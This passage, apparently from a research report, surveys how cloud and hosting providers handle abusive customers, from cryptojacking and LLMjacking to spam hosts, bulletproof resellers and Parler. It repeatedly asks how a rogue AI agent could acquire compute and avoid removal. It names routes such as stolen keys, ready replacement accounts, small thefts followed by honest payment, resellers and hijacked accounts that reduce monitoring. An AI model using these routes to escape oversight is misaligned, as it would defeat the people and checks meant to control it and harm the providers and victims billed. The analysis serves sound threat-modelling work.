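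Reputation could have played a part, since cryptocurrency had a bad year in 2022, but there is little evidence that it did. Neither Hetzner nor Microsoft gave it as a reason, and a company embarrassed by cryptocurrency would probably not have let it stay in its buildings under the colocation exception.

### Rules that providers may rarely enforce

Hetzner's block is solid evidence of enforcement against paying customers. Comparable evidence is hard to find for AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft, and a contract term alone doesn't show that anyone gets removed. The closest is a June 2021 post in the Microsoft Q&A thread *Is it possible to mine cryptocurrency in azure?*, in which a user explaining the restrictions links to another customer's request for help with a disabled subscription. That would be a single case, 18 months before the general ban, when most Azure offers already prohibited mining,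 and the link doesn't establish that the customer had paid.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that cloud providers tolerate paying miners. Providers don't publish lists of the customers they suspend, and a miner who broke the terms has little reason to complain in public. There may also have been very few paying miners to remove. Still, the mining cases don't show that mainstream clouds act firmly against abusers who pay.

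AWS's usual procedure would also tend to miss such a miner. AWS counts any violation of its service terms as abuse, but *Abuse notice FAQs*, on the company's help site AWS re:Post, says that the notice sent to a customer includes the abuse report AWS received, and that a customer who ignores the notice for 24 hours may have their machines blocked or their account suspended. Unlike a spammer, a miner who pays for the computing has no victims to complain, so AWS may never receive a report that would start this process.

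AWS could look for miners itself, but it has said that it doesn't inspect the contents of customers' machines. It said this in an undated statement about attacks on internet telephone systems from its servers, adding that the policy is part of the reason companies are comfortable running their business on AWS. Searching customers' machines for mining software would catch more miners, but it might drive away customers who are worth far more.

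Providers can detect mining without that kind of search, because mining software has to contact other computers to collect work and return results, and providers can see that traffic. Google was confident enough in its detection that in June 2023 it offered customers of the premium tier of its security product up to $1 million in reimbursement for unauthorised mining on their accounts, as Weiss (2023) reported in Fortune. Google was selling protection to account holders who didn't want to be billed for someone else's mining. A customer who mines on purpose and pays for it doesn't need that protection, and neither does an AI agent that rents a server for itself.

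## Customers whose payment was fraudulent

Until a fraudulent payment fails, the provider treats the abuser like any other paying customer. Some abusers open their own accounts and never pay, which leaves the provider with the loss. Others use a stolen card or break into someone else's account, so the bill goes first to a victim, who may not notice it.

### Charles Parks's training company

Charles O. Parks III, a cryptocurrency influencer from Omaha, Nebraska, mined Ether, Litecoin and Monero from January to August 2021 using computing from two large cloud providers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), he opened many accounts under different names and companies, including one called MultiMillionaire LLC. He used more than $3.5 million of computing without paying for any of it and mined nearly $1 million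 of cryptocurrency.

Prosecutors didn't name the providers, but one was based in Seattle and the other in Redmond, Washington. They were almost certainly AWS and Microsoft, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Alleged Cryptojacking Scheme Consumed $3.5 Million of Stolen Computing*. The trade publication DCD put the Seattle company's loss at $2.5 million and the Redmond company's at more than $969,000.

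A new account can't normally rent that much computing, because providers limit how many machines a new customer may run. They raise the limits for customers who ask and seem genuine. Parks asked, telling one provider that he was building a global online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. He had no such company or students, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. The providers gave him higher levels of service and let him defer his bills, according to the department's earlier *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*.

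The story worked partly because it explained the heavy usage. When a new account starts running many machines, the provider can't tell from usage alone whether the customer is growing fast or stealing. Parks used a little over $300,000 of computing a month on average at the Seattle company. If he had paid, he would have brought in almost $4 million a year, and the sales staff would have wanted to help him grow.

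The providers asked Parks about questionable data usage and his mounting unpaid balances, but he deflected their questions. The Justice Department's announcements don't give dates for these inquiries, but at least some came late, since his debts were already growing when the providers asked about them.

One provider went further than asking questions and suspended accounts for non-payment and fraud. Reddick, in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, reports that Parks allegedly had five accounts there and twice was using a new one within a day of the company suspending the previous one. Suspending his accounts did not keep him out, and Docker had the same trouble with its free-tier miners. A rogue AI agent could be even harder to keep out, since it could prepare its next account before losing the current one, and current AI models can easily write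 a plausible business plan or a polite reply to a billing department.

The police and courts acted much more slowly than the providers. Police arrested Parks in April 2024, two years and eight months after the mining ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, with restitution to be set later. Punishment this slow might deter some human fraudsters, but it would be little use against software that needs a server only for the next few weeks.

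Parks also earned far more from each dollar of computing than the miners on free tiers. He used about $3.60 of computing for each dollar of cryptocurrency he mined, while Morin estimated that the free-tier miners used $750. Parks would have profited at any price below about 28% of the list price, so a small fee would not have stopped him. He would have lost heavily at full price, so his scheme depended on not paying most of the bill.

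### Why providers give credit to strangers

Someone had apparently used the same method more than three years earlier. In October 2019 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Ho Jun Jia, also known as Matthew Ho, in *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. Prosecutors alleged that between October 2017 and February 2018 Ho used the stolen identity and card details of a prominent California video-game developer to open accounts at several American providers, including AWS. He too allegedly talked providers into higher limits and deferred billing. He ran up more than $5 million in unpaid bills and was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume of data.

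If the Seattle company was AWS and the allegations against Ho are true, AWS fell for much the same trick twice. That wasn't necessarily careless, because stricter checks can lose a provider more money than fraud does. Suppose a provider offers deferred billing to 100 fast-growing customers. Ninety-nine are honest and each bring in $200,000 of profit a year, and the other is a fraudster who costs the provider $2.5 million. A stricter check that caught the fraudster but drove away 13 honest customers would lose the provider $2.6 million in profit, slightly more than the fraud cost.

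These numbers are invented, but a provider that thinks this way will accept some fraud as a cost of winning large customers. The calculation includes only the provider's own losses. If the fraudster were a rogue AI that went on to attack hospitals, the level of customer checks that was most profitable for the provider would have been far too low.

In Ho's case, the game developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. The provider that sent those bills, whether AWS or another, received its normal price for the stolen computing, so in its accounts Ho would have looked the same as any large paying customer.

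### When the bill goes to a real customer

An abuser can avoid the checks on new customers by hijacking an existing account, usually with a stolen password or access key (a string of characters that lets software use the account without a person logging in). The hijacker then starts machines, and the provider bills the account's owner, who already has a working card and a record of paying.

For years, hijackers mostly mined cryptocurrency. Google has published figures on this since its first Threat Horizons report, announced in *Illicit coin mining, ransomware, APTs target cloud users* (Mechler and Rosenblatt, 2021). According to the security news service Cyware, 86% of the 50 recently compromised Google Cloud machines in that report had been used for mining. The previous section's figure of 65% of compromised accounts comes from a later edition.

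The latest edition, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), emphasises theft of data, which was the target in 73% of the cloud-related incidents that Google's investigators at Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025. This doesn't show that mining has declined, because Mandiant's cases are a very different sample from the 50 machines. Mandiant handles break-ins at many providers, and companies probably don't hire it just because of an unexpected mining bill. The report also describes attackers installing mining software within about 48 hours of a flaw in a popular web framework being disclosed.

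Hijackers tend to keep mining until the victim notices slower machines and a higher bill, The Register reports. That can take months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Northern Minnesota Man Indicted for “Cryptojacking” Scheme* accuses Joshua Armbrust of mining on the accounts of his former employer, the payment company Digital River, from December 2020 to May 2021. He had resigned ten months before the mining began. A company with a large cloud bill can easily overlook an increase, and its provider has no overdue invoice to investigate as long as the company pays.

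The account's owner normally owes the bill, and any refund is largely up to the provider. AWS has reduced bills in related cases. It cut one from $6,531 to $1,894 after a customer's own AI agent overspent. The size of the refund affects whether the provider gains from the theft. Suppose a hijacker uses $10,000 of computing that costs the provider $6,000 to supply. The provider makes $4,000 if the victim pays in full, breaks even if it refunds 40%, and loses $6,000 if it refunds everything.

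Even a provider that refunds nothing has some reason to catch hijackers, because the victim is a customer who can leave. In the first section's model, this counts as *H*, harm to other customers.

Google has gone further than discretionary refunds by sharing some customers' losses from cryptomining attacks, under the offer that Weiss reported in 2023. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* sets out the terms. The customer must subscribe to one of the two higher tiers of Google's security product, follow its security guidance, and file a claim within 30 days of the start of the attack. If Google failed to detect the mining, it gives the customer credit towards future bills, up to $1 million in any 12 months.

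The credit covers costs only until Google sends a warning. After that, the customer is responsible for stopping the attack and paying for it. If a hijacker uses $20,000 of computing a day for ten days and Google sends its warning at the end of the third day, Google owes $60,000 in credit and the customer bears the other $140,000. Google therefore owes more the longer it takes to detect the mining. It told SecurityWeek that its approach "puts our skin in the game".

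Google's exposure is smaller than the headline figure. The credits expire after 12 months and presumably cost Google less than their face value. An alert that an account's credentials have leaked counts as a warning, even though it doesn't mention mining. The offer covers only certain Linux virtual machines.

The loss can therefore fall on different people, and their reasons to look for the abuser differ accordingly:

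| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Who has a financial reason to look |
|---|---|---|
| Customer runs up a debt and never pays | Provider | Provider, once it doubts it will be paid |
| Stolen card, and the cardholder disputes the charge | Provider, when the bank takes the money back | Cardholder at first, then the provider |
| Stolen card, and the cardholder pays without noticing | Cardholder | Cardholder |
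| Hijacked account, no refund | Account's owner | Owner; the provider mainly to avoid losing a customer |
| Hijacked account, full refund | Provider | Provider; the owner until the refund is certain |
| Hijacked account under Google's mining offer | Google before the warning, the owner after it | Google to detect the mining, the owner to stop it |

A disputed card payment can take weeks or months to be reversed, and by then the abuser has already used the computing power. The provider's best chance to limit its loss is therefore to spot the stolen card at the start.

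### Stolen access to AI models

Google's mining offer doesn't cover the theft of AI model access, which has become a much faster way to run up someone else's bill. The cloud-security company Sysdig uses the term LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model) for accessing cloud-hosted AI models through stolen credentials or exposed connections. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes break-ins that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars.

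*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one such case, in which a thief made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of almost $1 million. The thief was supplying Jet Night, a service that sells supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys.

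*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to favour this kind of theft over cryptojacking. That is plausible because the coins a miner makes are worth far less than the computing stolen to make them, whereas Jet Night's subscribers want the AI itself, so a thief can sell it to them directly. Like the subscribers, a rogue AI would want to use the computing itself, in its case to run on, and wouldn't need to turn it into money.

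The victims themselves seem to have cut off much of the thieves' access. Markovic writes that Jet Night announced several outages to its subscribers, probably because victims had discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Another group tested its stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alarms.

Small customers are badly placed to do this work. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. In 2026, AWS charged it $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had stolen access keys from one of the agency's machines and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out AI models.

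The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that used a cheap model, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had made all models available by default instead of having customers turn on each one. This is convenient for customers and good for sales, but it also made the stolen keys more valuable.

AWS could have noticed the theft much sooner than the agency did. Its activity log records requests to a model within minutes, but costs can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data that its budget alarms use. If the spending was spread evenly over the day, the charges used up the agency's normal monthly budget about every minute and a half. According to InfoQ, the alert came from the credit card, not from AWS.

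Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work for AWS, argued that a company truly obsessed with its customers would make billing close to immediate. AWS may have good technical reasons for the billing delay, and a sudden jump in usage can come from a successful product launch that nobody wants to interrupt. Still, AWS has less reason to fix the delay if customers pay for most of the usage during it. InfoQ doesn't report whether the agency got a refund.

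### What a rogue AI could do before the payment fails

A rogue AI that paid with a stolen card would look like a good customer until the cardholder disputed the charge. The provider would then lose money on every further hour, and would probably remove the AI as readily as it removed free-tier miners. The same would happen with a hijacked account once the owner complained and the provider had to consider a refund.

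That delay has ranged from hours for the victims of LLMjacking to months for Parks's providers, and an abuser can use a lot of computing in that time. At the B300 index rate of November 2026, the agency's $14,000 would rent ten eight-GPU servers for a day, and Parks's $3.5 million would rent them for eight months. Even a day might be long enough for an AI to copy itself to another provider or steal another set of keys, in which case a firm response after the payment failed would come too late.

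*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China run AI on their victims' computing power, which also reduces outside monitoring of what they do. A rogue AI would have the same reasons to run itself in someone else's account, since it would gain computing power and face less monitoring.

But theft would also be risky for a rogue AI, because victims who lose money want to know why. An AI that could earn the $42,000 a month that a B300 server costs would be safer paying for one. Fraud controls would therefore tend to catch AIs that were poor or careless. An AI could also steal just enough computing to get started and pay honestly from then on. If nobody had traced the thefts before it started paying, the provider would have no failed payments to prompt an investigation.

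## Spammers and criminals who paid their hosts

Around 2000, some large network companies knowingly sold service to spammers under contracts that waived the usual ban on spam, so spammers could often get online without stolen cards or hijacked accounts.

### Pink contracts

Anti-spam activists called a provider's deal to host a spammer a "pink contract", after the colour of Spam, the tinned meat. According to the hackers' glossary entry *pink contract*, providers usually signed because they could charge a spammer far more than a normal client. Techdirt's *ISPs Signing Spammers To Pink Contracts* (2001) also reported that struggling providers charged spammers extra for the risk.

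The two best-documented contracts became public in late 2000, when the anti-spam group Spamhaus obtained copies. IT World Canada's *PSINet and AT&T caught serving up spam* describes both. AT&T had agreed in February to host websites for NevadaHosting, and the contract acknowledged that spam sent from elsewhere would advertise them. PSINet, another large network company, had agreed to let the marketing firm Cajunnet send mass quantities of "opt-out commercial email" from its network. Press reports gave no price for either contract, so the evidence that spammers paid a premium is limited to general statements like Techdirt's.

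Both companies blamed their own staff. AT&T said a sales representative had altered its standard contract without permission, and PSINet said a junior lawyer had missed the clause. These explanations may well have been true, though they were convenient. John Mozena of the Coalition Against Unsolicited E-mail had no reason to protect either company, yet in E-Commerce Times' *Major ISPs Boot Spammers* he blamed most of the large providers' spam problems on overeager and undereducated salespeople.

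PSINet dropped Cajunnet only after press reports exposed the contract. AT&T cancelled its contract with NevadaHosting in August, before the publicity, but by then spam had been advertising NevadaHosting's sites for six months and AT&T had received a few thousand complaints. Both companies promised to train their sales staff. PSINet's spokesman said that checking the background of every customer was "just not a viable thing to do" commercially.

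A special contract could also stop a provider from removing a spammer it no longer wanted. PaeTec, a provider near Rochester, New York, tried to disconnect the bulk mailer MonsterHut in 2001, but MonsterHut had a signed addendum to PaeTec's acceptable use policy. According to a CNET report quoted by Woeber, the addendum let PaeTec end the agreement if more than 2% of recipients complained. A spammer could therefore send a million messages and draw 20,000 complaints without crossing the threshold.

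PaeTec argued that the threshold covered only MonsterHut's legitimate mailings, but a judge upheld an injunction against disconnecting the company, as Out-Law reported. HITB's *ISP Can Finally Disconnect Spammer, Court Rules* (2002) reports that an appeals court reversed the decision in May 2002, more than a year after the dispute began. PaeTec had to keep MonsterHut online until that ruling, and then cut it off.

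AWS's standard terms would avoid most of this trouble because they allow immediate suspension for a security risk. But large customers often negotiate their own terms, so a rogue AI that rented enough computing might get a salesperson to promise it a notice period.

### Whether spammers really paid

Hosts may not have collected all of the premium they charged on pink contracts. In June 2004, a contributor to the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list wrote that spammers never paid their bills (NANOG, 2004). He said that they signed huge bandwidth contracts, and that the expected revenue made colleagues reluctant to remove them. He imagined a colleague objecting that a customer worth $20,000 a month couldn't be shut off over "a few" complaints, whether there were 3 or 2,000.

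Another contributor had written that providers could often remove a customer more quickly and easily for non-payment than for abuse, because a customer who didn't pay brought in no "perceived revenue" and the removal needed fewer checks. He had dealt with such removals, so this is direct testimony that payment slowed providers down, but it is one frustrated engineer's opinion, and he gave no figures.

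If both contributors were right, a spammer was protected by the revenue that salespeople expected, which might never arrive. In the first section's terms, the salespeople acted as if *p*, the chance of being paid, were 1. A rogue AI that paid its first few invoices early would look like an even better customer.

### How blocklists made spam the host's problem

Spam mostly harms people who have no contract with the spammer's host. Blocklists, which are published lists of internet addresses that send or support spam, made the host's other customers suffer too. Mail servers around the world use them to reject mail from those addresses.

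*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) explains that Spamhaus usually starts by listing only the spammer's own IP address and notifying the owner of the address range. If the spam continues, Spamhaus can extend the listing to a block of 256 addresses and eventually to the host's whole network. Email from the host's honest customers then stops getting through too.

Suppose a host rents out a block of 256 addresses, one to a spammer who pays $500 a month and the rest to small businesses that pay $20 a month each. While a blocklist covers only the spammer's address, the host loses nothing by keeping the spammer. Once the blocklist covers all 256 addresses, the small businesses start to leave. Evicting the spammer would cost the host about $117 if the server stood empty for a week, which is less than the $120 it would lose if six small businesses were gone for a month.

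Savvis, an American hosting company, faced this choice on a much larger scale. When it took over the assets of Cable & Wireless in 2004, Spamhaus's founder, Steve Linford, told the network operators' group NANOG that he hoped Savvis would remove the many spammers there, because its acceptable use policy was probably the best in the industry. Five months later, *Active Spam Support By Savvis Communications* (Terranson, 2004) published extracts from leaked internal memos. According to one, Savvis's email-marketing customers were worth $250,000 to $2 million a month, and SPEWS (an anonymous volunteer blocklist) and others were blocking Savvis's mail. The memo suggested changing addresses frequently and suing SPEWS.

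The writer of another memo feared that Savvis would soon be unable to sell to "upstanding corporations". Savvis's internal discussions thus included *H*, the harm to other customers, but for some time it didn't outweigh the revenue. On the day the memos came out, Savvis agreed to remove 146 customers. If those customers brought in all the revenue in the memo, they paid an average of roughly $1,700 to $13,700 a month each. TheWHIR's *MCI Hosting Spam Gang, Spamhaus Says* (2005) reported that Savvis dropped 40 spammers that month, so it may not have removed all 146.

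Terranson credited Linford with brokering the deal. The blocking, the leak and the negotiation all came before the removals, so it is unclear which of them was decisive. A good acceptable use policy was not enough to bring about the removals.

Blocklists had less power over the largest networks. In May 2001, a blocklist added 128 addresses belonging to an AT&T customer. A network engineer signing as amar (2001) expected the listing to do AT&T little harm, except perhaps to its image. Blocking all of AT&T would have stopped a lot of wanted mail, and mail operators might have abandoned any blocklist that tried it.

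MCI, one of the world's largest internet providers, also kept hosting spammers for longer. *Spamhaus Accuses MCI of Hosting Spam Gangs* (Wagner, 2005) reports Spamhaus's estimate that MCI made $5 million a year from 187 spam gangs, or about $2,200 a month from each. Spamhaus said it had repeatedly notified MCI about them.

One disputed customer, Send-Safe, sold software for sending spam. According to Linford, the MCI executive Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, replied that selling such software didn't violate MCI's terms. O'Reilly's *Protest brewing against Internet pioneer* (2005) reports that activists planned an ethics complaint against Cerf on the day he was named a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They were trying to embarrass an individual, presumably because they had few other ways to put pressure on MCI.

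Blocklists would probably be less effective against a rogue AI than against spammers. They work because a host's other customers need to send email, but a company that rents GPUs to train a model may never send any from those machines. To have the same effect, a blocklist for rogue AI would have to interrupt something those customers need, such as access to code repositories or data, and the companies that run those services would have to agree to use it.

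### Inside a host that ignored most complaints

The best evidence on what makes a reluctant host act on abuse comes from a Dutch company that law enforcement had called a bulletproof host. Dutch investigators raided it in 2020 and copied its records. Bijmans and colleagues, who don't name the company, analysed 1.3 million abuse reports it had received since 2011 and checked which ones had led it to notify the customer responsible.

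| Type of abuse | Reports | Reports followed by a notice to the customer | Median time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material and other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% | Under an hour |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours |
| Botnet control and attacks that flood a target with traffic | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 68 hours |
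| Port scanning and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 47 hours |
| Copyright and trademark | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 124 hours |

The company's response depended heavily on who complained. It forwarded 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports and 84% of its reports of servers controlling botnets (networks of hijacked computers). It also responded to Level 3, a network it exchanged traffic with, possibly because it feared losing the connection. It rarely responded to automated complaints from other people's servers when someone on its network tried to guess their passwords.

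In December 2011 the company told a customer that it was finally acting on his website because Spamhaus had listed more and more of its network over the same accusation. Spamhaus had first listed the customer's addresses, "and we didn't care", then several larger blocks, and then the entire network, so that thousands of people couldn't send email. Spamhaus's reports may also have been more reliable than the others the company received. Netcraft, which checks phishing reports carefully before sending them, got a response to 72% of its reports without any comparable power to punish the company.

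The company treated floods of attack traffic differently because they damaged its own network. It looked for them instead of waiting for complaints, and slowed or stopped the servers responsible. The researchers found that it had terminated only four customers in nine years, all for these attacks.

Government pressure had some effect too. As the Dutch justice ministry focused more on bad hosts, the share of reports about child sexual abuse material that led to a notice rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020. But the company never terminated a customer over this material. It shut down one image-hosting site after four years and 585 reports, and only because law enforcement forced it to.

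One company with a bad reputation doesn't represent the whole industry, and most hosts probably do better. But its records suggest that a host like it might tolerate a rogue AI that searched other networks for weaknesses. Such an agent would mostly cause complaints about scanning and password guessing, which the company usually ignored. One customer drew 29,623 complaints in two years, mostly about scanning, with no apparent effect on how the company handled them.

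### Disconnecting the whole host

If a host won't remove criminal customers, the networks that connect it to the internet can disconnect it. This happened to McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose servers controlled several of the largest spam botnets. In November 2008, Brian Krebs of The Washington Post took evidence about McColo to the two companies that connected it, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and both cut it off. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once.

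The disconnection was quick and thorough, but the botnets' operators still had their hijacked computers and needed only new servers to control them. By the following spring, a few months later, spam was back to about its earlier level.

McColo was a paying customer of both networks, and security researchers had complained about the company for a long time. Losing its fees mattered little to companies of that size, while a story in a national newspaper would have embarrassed them. This is one of the clearest cases of providers dropping a paying abuser, but they acted only after an outsider had collected the evidence and was about to publish it.

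McColo was also an easy target because it ran its own network. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) names it among the early bulletproof hosts whose networks stood out for high levels of abuse. Later bulletproof hosts avoided standing out by renting servers from ordinary companies, where their customers' traffic mixed with everyone else's.

### Resale as a shield

Spammers were already using resellers, companies that rent servers or connections and then rent them to others. Engineers at the large networks complained that a spammer was only "a customer of a customer", as one told the network operators' group NANOG. The networks could see which reseller had bought a connection, but not who was using it.

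Removal through a reseller was slow. Morrow (2004), an engineer at MCI, said that when people complained, MCI notified the reseller, which got three strikes to deal with the problem before MCI blocked the address. This could take a month, and the spammer then signed up with another reseller for about $50. Critics answered that MCI could have imposed stricter rules on its resellers and had chosen to profit from spam. Morrow and the critics could both be right, since MCI may not have known who the spammers were and had little financial reason to find out.

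A network can also threaten the reseller. In the case Techdirt described, a small provider had signed a pink contract without telling Verio, the company whose service it resold. When complaints reached Verio, it considered cutting off the entire provider.

MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica, ran a marketplace for resold servers. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and arrested two men. Noroozian and colleagues then analysed the seized records, which covered more than seven years. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers on MaxiDed's site and stated which abuses they allowed on each server, such as running fake pharmacies or scanning the internet for targets. When a customer paid, the merchant rented the server from an ordinary hosting company, and MaxiDed took 20% of the sale.

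The marketplace used servers from 394 ordinary hosts, which received the normal retail price or a discounted reseller price. The criminals paid a little more than honest customers would have. The median physical server cost $146 a month if MaxiDed permitted abuse on it and $95 otherwise, and the median virtual server cost $35 instead of $25. Only the riskiest category was much more expensive, at $174 a month, about 3.5 times the $50 median for servers with no permitted abuse.

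MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over the whole period but kept only about $280,000 before paying for staff, offices and equipment. Its owners made far more from DepFile, their file-sharing service and a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile made $4.4 million in profit on servers it rented through MaxiDed, while running up a debt of about $400,000 to MaxiDed.

Before the lease ended, the ordinary hosts shut down about one in five of the servers on which MaxiDed permitted abuse, so most of the criminals' servers ran for as long as the customer had paid. The hosts also shut down 16% of the servers on which MaxiDed had not permitted abuse, some of which customers abused anyway.

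Customers limited their losses by renting for short periods. Those in the riskiest category typically paid for 31 days at a time. About 19% of their servers went down before the rental ended, with a median loss of six days, so the average customer lost roughly 4% of the rent, or $6 to $7 on a $174 server. An abuser can therefore treat eviction as a minor running cost.

The merchants didn't announce themselves, and many of the 394 hosts may never have received a complaint, so it would be wrong to conclude that the hosts knowingly kept criminals for the money. In 2017, none of the five blocklists with data for that year flagged more than 40 of the 906 addresses from which MaxiDed's customers ran websites. In a sample from 22 reputable hosts, the public address records showed a reseller in only 24% of cases, and none mentioned MaxiDed.

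Resale thus hides much of the information that would lead a provider to act. The host sees a customer that pays on time, and outsiders who trace the abuse find the name of a respectable company. A rogue AI could also rent through a reseller, and it wouldn't need to hide from the reseller if the reseller didn't care. MaxiDed's customers bought only about a fifth of the abuse-permitting packages on offer, so it had plenty of such servers to spare.

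A month on a typical MaxiDed server cost less than three hours on the eight-GPU machine from the first section. A merchant reselling GPU servers would need much more capital, and its supplier would have more reason to ask who was using them. MaxiDed is therefore a better precedent for an agent that runs on cheap servers than for one that needs its own GPUs.

### Funnull and American sanctions

Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, used similar methods on the largest clouds. It ran a content delivery network, a service that passes web traffic through many servers so that sites load quickly and are harder to take down. Many of its customers ran fake investment sites. In January 2025, the security company Silent Push and the independent journalist Brian Krebs reported that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 internet addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The two clouds had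 taken down most of them, but Funnull kept obtaining new ones.

Amazon replied that Funnull had obtained the accounts by fraud and never paid for them, so the abuse cost Amazon money. If so, Funnull belongs with the customers whose payment was fraudulent, and its removal is weak evidence of how Amazon treats abusers who pay.

Amazon answered the suggestion that it tolerated Funnull by pointing to its losses as proof that it had every reason to act. That is a fair argument, but it implies that Amazon would have had less reason to act if Funnull had paid.

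On 29 May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. It linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI and put American victims' reported losses at more than $200 million. It also said Funnull bought IP addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to criminals. This seems to conflict with Amazon's statement that Funnull never paid, although the Treasury may have meant other providers or used "bought" loosely.

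American companies may not do business with anyone under sanctions, and the Treasury can fine them even if they didn't know whom they were serving. Sanctions therefore raise *L*, the expected legal and reputational loss, even when the customer pays on time. For a large cloud provider, the possible penalty would far exceed the rent on 1,200 addresses.

However, the sanctions came four months after the January reports, and the Treasury has to name the company, person or cryptocurrency wallet it is sanctioning. A rogue AI could rent through an unlisted company and replace its wallet much faster than the Treasury could update its list.

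### What abuse counts say about ordinary hosts

Criminals who seek out tolerant hosts are unusual, so researchers have also studied how much abuse occurs at hosts in general. Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, counted phishing sites at 45,358 hosting providers. Four facts about each host's size and type of business, such as how many websites it served and how many of them shared an address, explained 84% of the variation in these counts.

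The researchers then compared 105 closely matched hosts in more detail. Hosts with more popular websites had more phishing, as did those with more sites running widely used publishing software such as WordPress, which attackers know how to break into. Hosts that charged more had less phishing. These factors explained 77% of the remaining variation. The researchers concluded that a host's security efforts have only a minor effect on its phishing count.

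A high phishing count is therefore weak evidence that a host tolerates criminals for their money, and a low count doesn't show that it would turn them away. Most phishing sites sit on accounts that attackers have broken into, so the paying customer is usually a victim who would be glad to have the page removed. The counts also leave out how long each site stayed up, which would be better evidence of the host's willingness to act. Hosts with higher prices might have less phishing because they spend more on security, or because their customers look after their sites better.

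Interviews give more direct evidence of hosts' motives. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) asked people at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries how they handle warnings of security problems. Most companies dealt with the warnings routinely and accepted that they should remove phishing pages, malware and illegal material, but they saw the weaknesses that had let attackers in as the customer's problem. Low fees and the number of daily break-ins discouraged them from doing more, and individual employees often decided what to do in each case.

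People who volunteer to discuss their company's security probably work for better hosts than average, and they may describe their employer's conduct generously. The interviews were also about careless customers, so they don't show how these hosts would treat a profitable customer who meant harm. They do suggest that an ordinary host would delete a scam page that a rogue AI had put up, if someone reported it. A fee of a few dollars a month doesn't cover the time it would take to find out who had put the page there and whether the same customer was running anything else.

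## Lawful customers dropped under public pressure

Hosts rarely have to defend deleting a phishing page, because phishing is a crime. But providers have also dropped customers that no court had ruled against, because of what those customers published or let their users publish. The pressure to drop them came from the press, politicians, campaigners and sometimes the providers' own staff, while blocklists and sanctions played little part.

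### Parler's last two months at AWS

Parler, a social network that competed with Twitter and moderated its users' posts very lightly, became an AWS customer in June 2018. Its bill was negligible at first but had grown to more than $300,000 a month by January 2021, according to sources who spoke to BuzzFeed News. At the index rate of November 2026, that much money would rent about 57 B300 GPUs, or seven eight-GPU servers.

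Amazon Web Services (AWS) first complained to Parler about violent posts on 17 November 2020, when it sent two examples and asked how Parler handled such content. In its court filing *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021), AWS said it had reported more than 100 further examples over the next seven weeks, including calls to assassinate politicians and shoot police officers. It said Parler removed some of them late, or only after several reminders.

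AWS also wanted to keep the account. Parler (2021) told the court that AWS tried in November and December to sell it proprietary software that would have made leaving AWS harder. In mid-December an AWS account manager wrote to Parler about the abuse reports and promised to be "definitely in this journey with you". Parler's chief policy officer, Amy Peikoff (2021), swore in *Declaration of Amy Peikoff* that AWS flagged no specific posts between 19 December and 8 January. On 6 January, the day supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, AWS forwarded a general complaint. The next day it told Parler to consider that complaint "resolved".

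Two days later AWS decided to cut Parler off. By then Twitter had banned Trump, new users had flooded into Parler, and Parler had a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. Apple had removed Parler's app after giving it 24 hours to deal with the problem, Google had removed the app too, and Amazon employees were publicly calling for AWS to drop Parler. On 9 January AWS told Parler that it would suspend service at 11:59 p.m. the following day, which Parler described as just over 24 hours' notice.

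Peikoff said Parler's volunteer jurors had reviewed all but about 1,000 of the 26,000 posts by the end of 10 January. Peikoff asked AWS that afternoon to reconsider. AWS offered to arrange a call but suspended the service that night, having already concluded that volunteers couldn't keep up with the growth in violent posts.

Amazon also had a more direct reason to drop Parler. *Amazon's other reason for booting Parler* (Rosenblatt and Dolmetsch, 2021) reports that Amazon executives cited threats by Parler users against the company's delivery drivers and staff. Most providers that host harmful customers don't face such threats.

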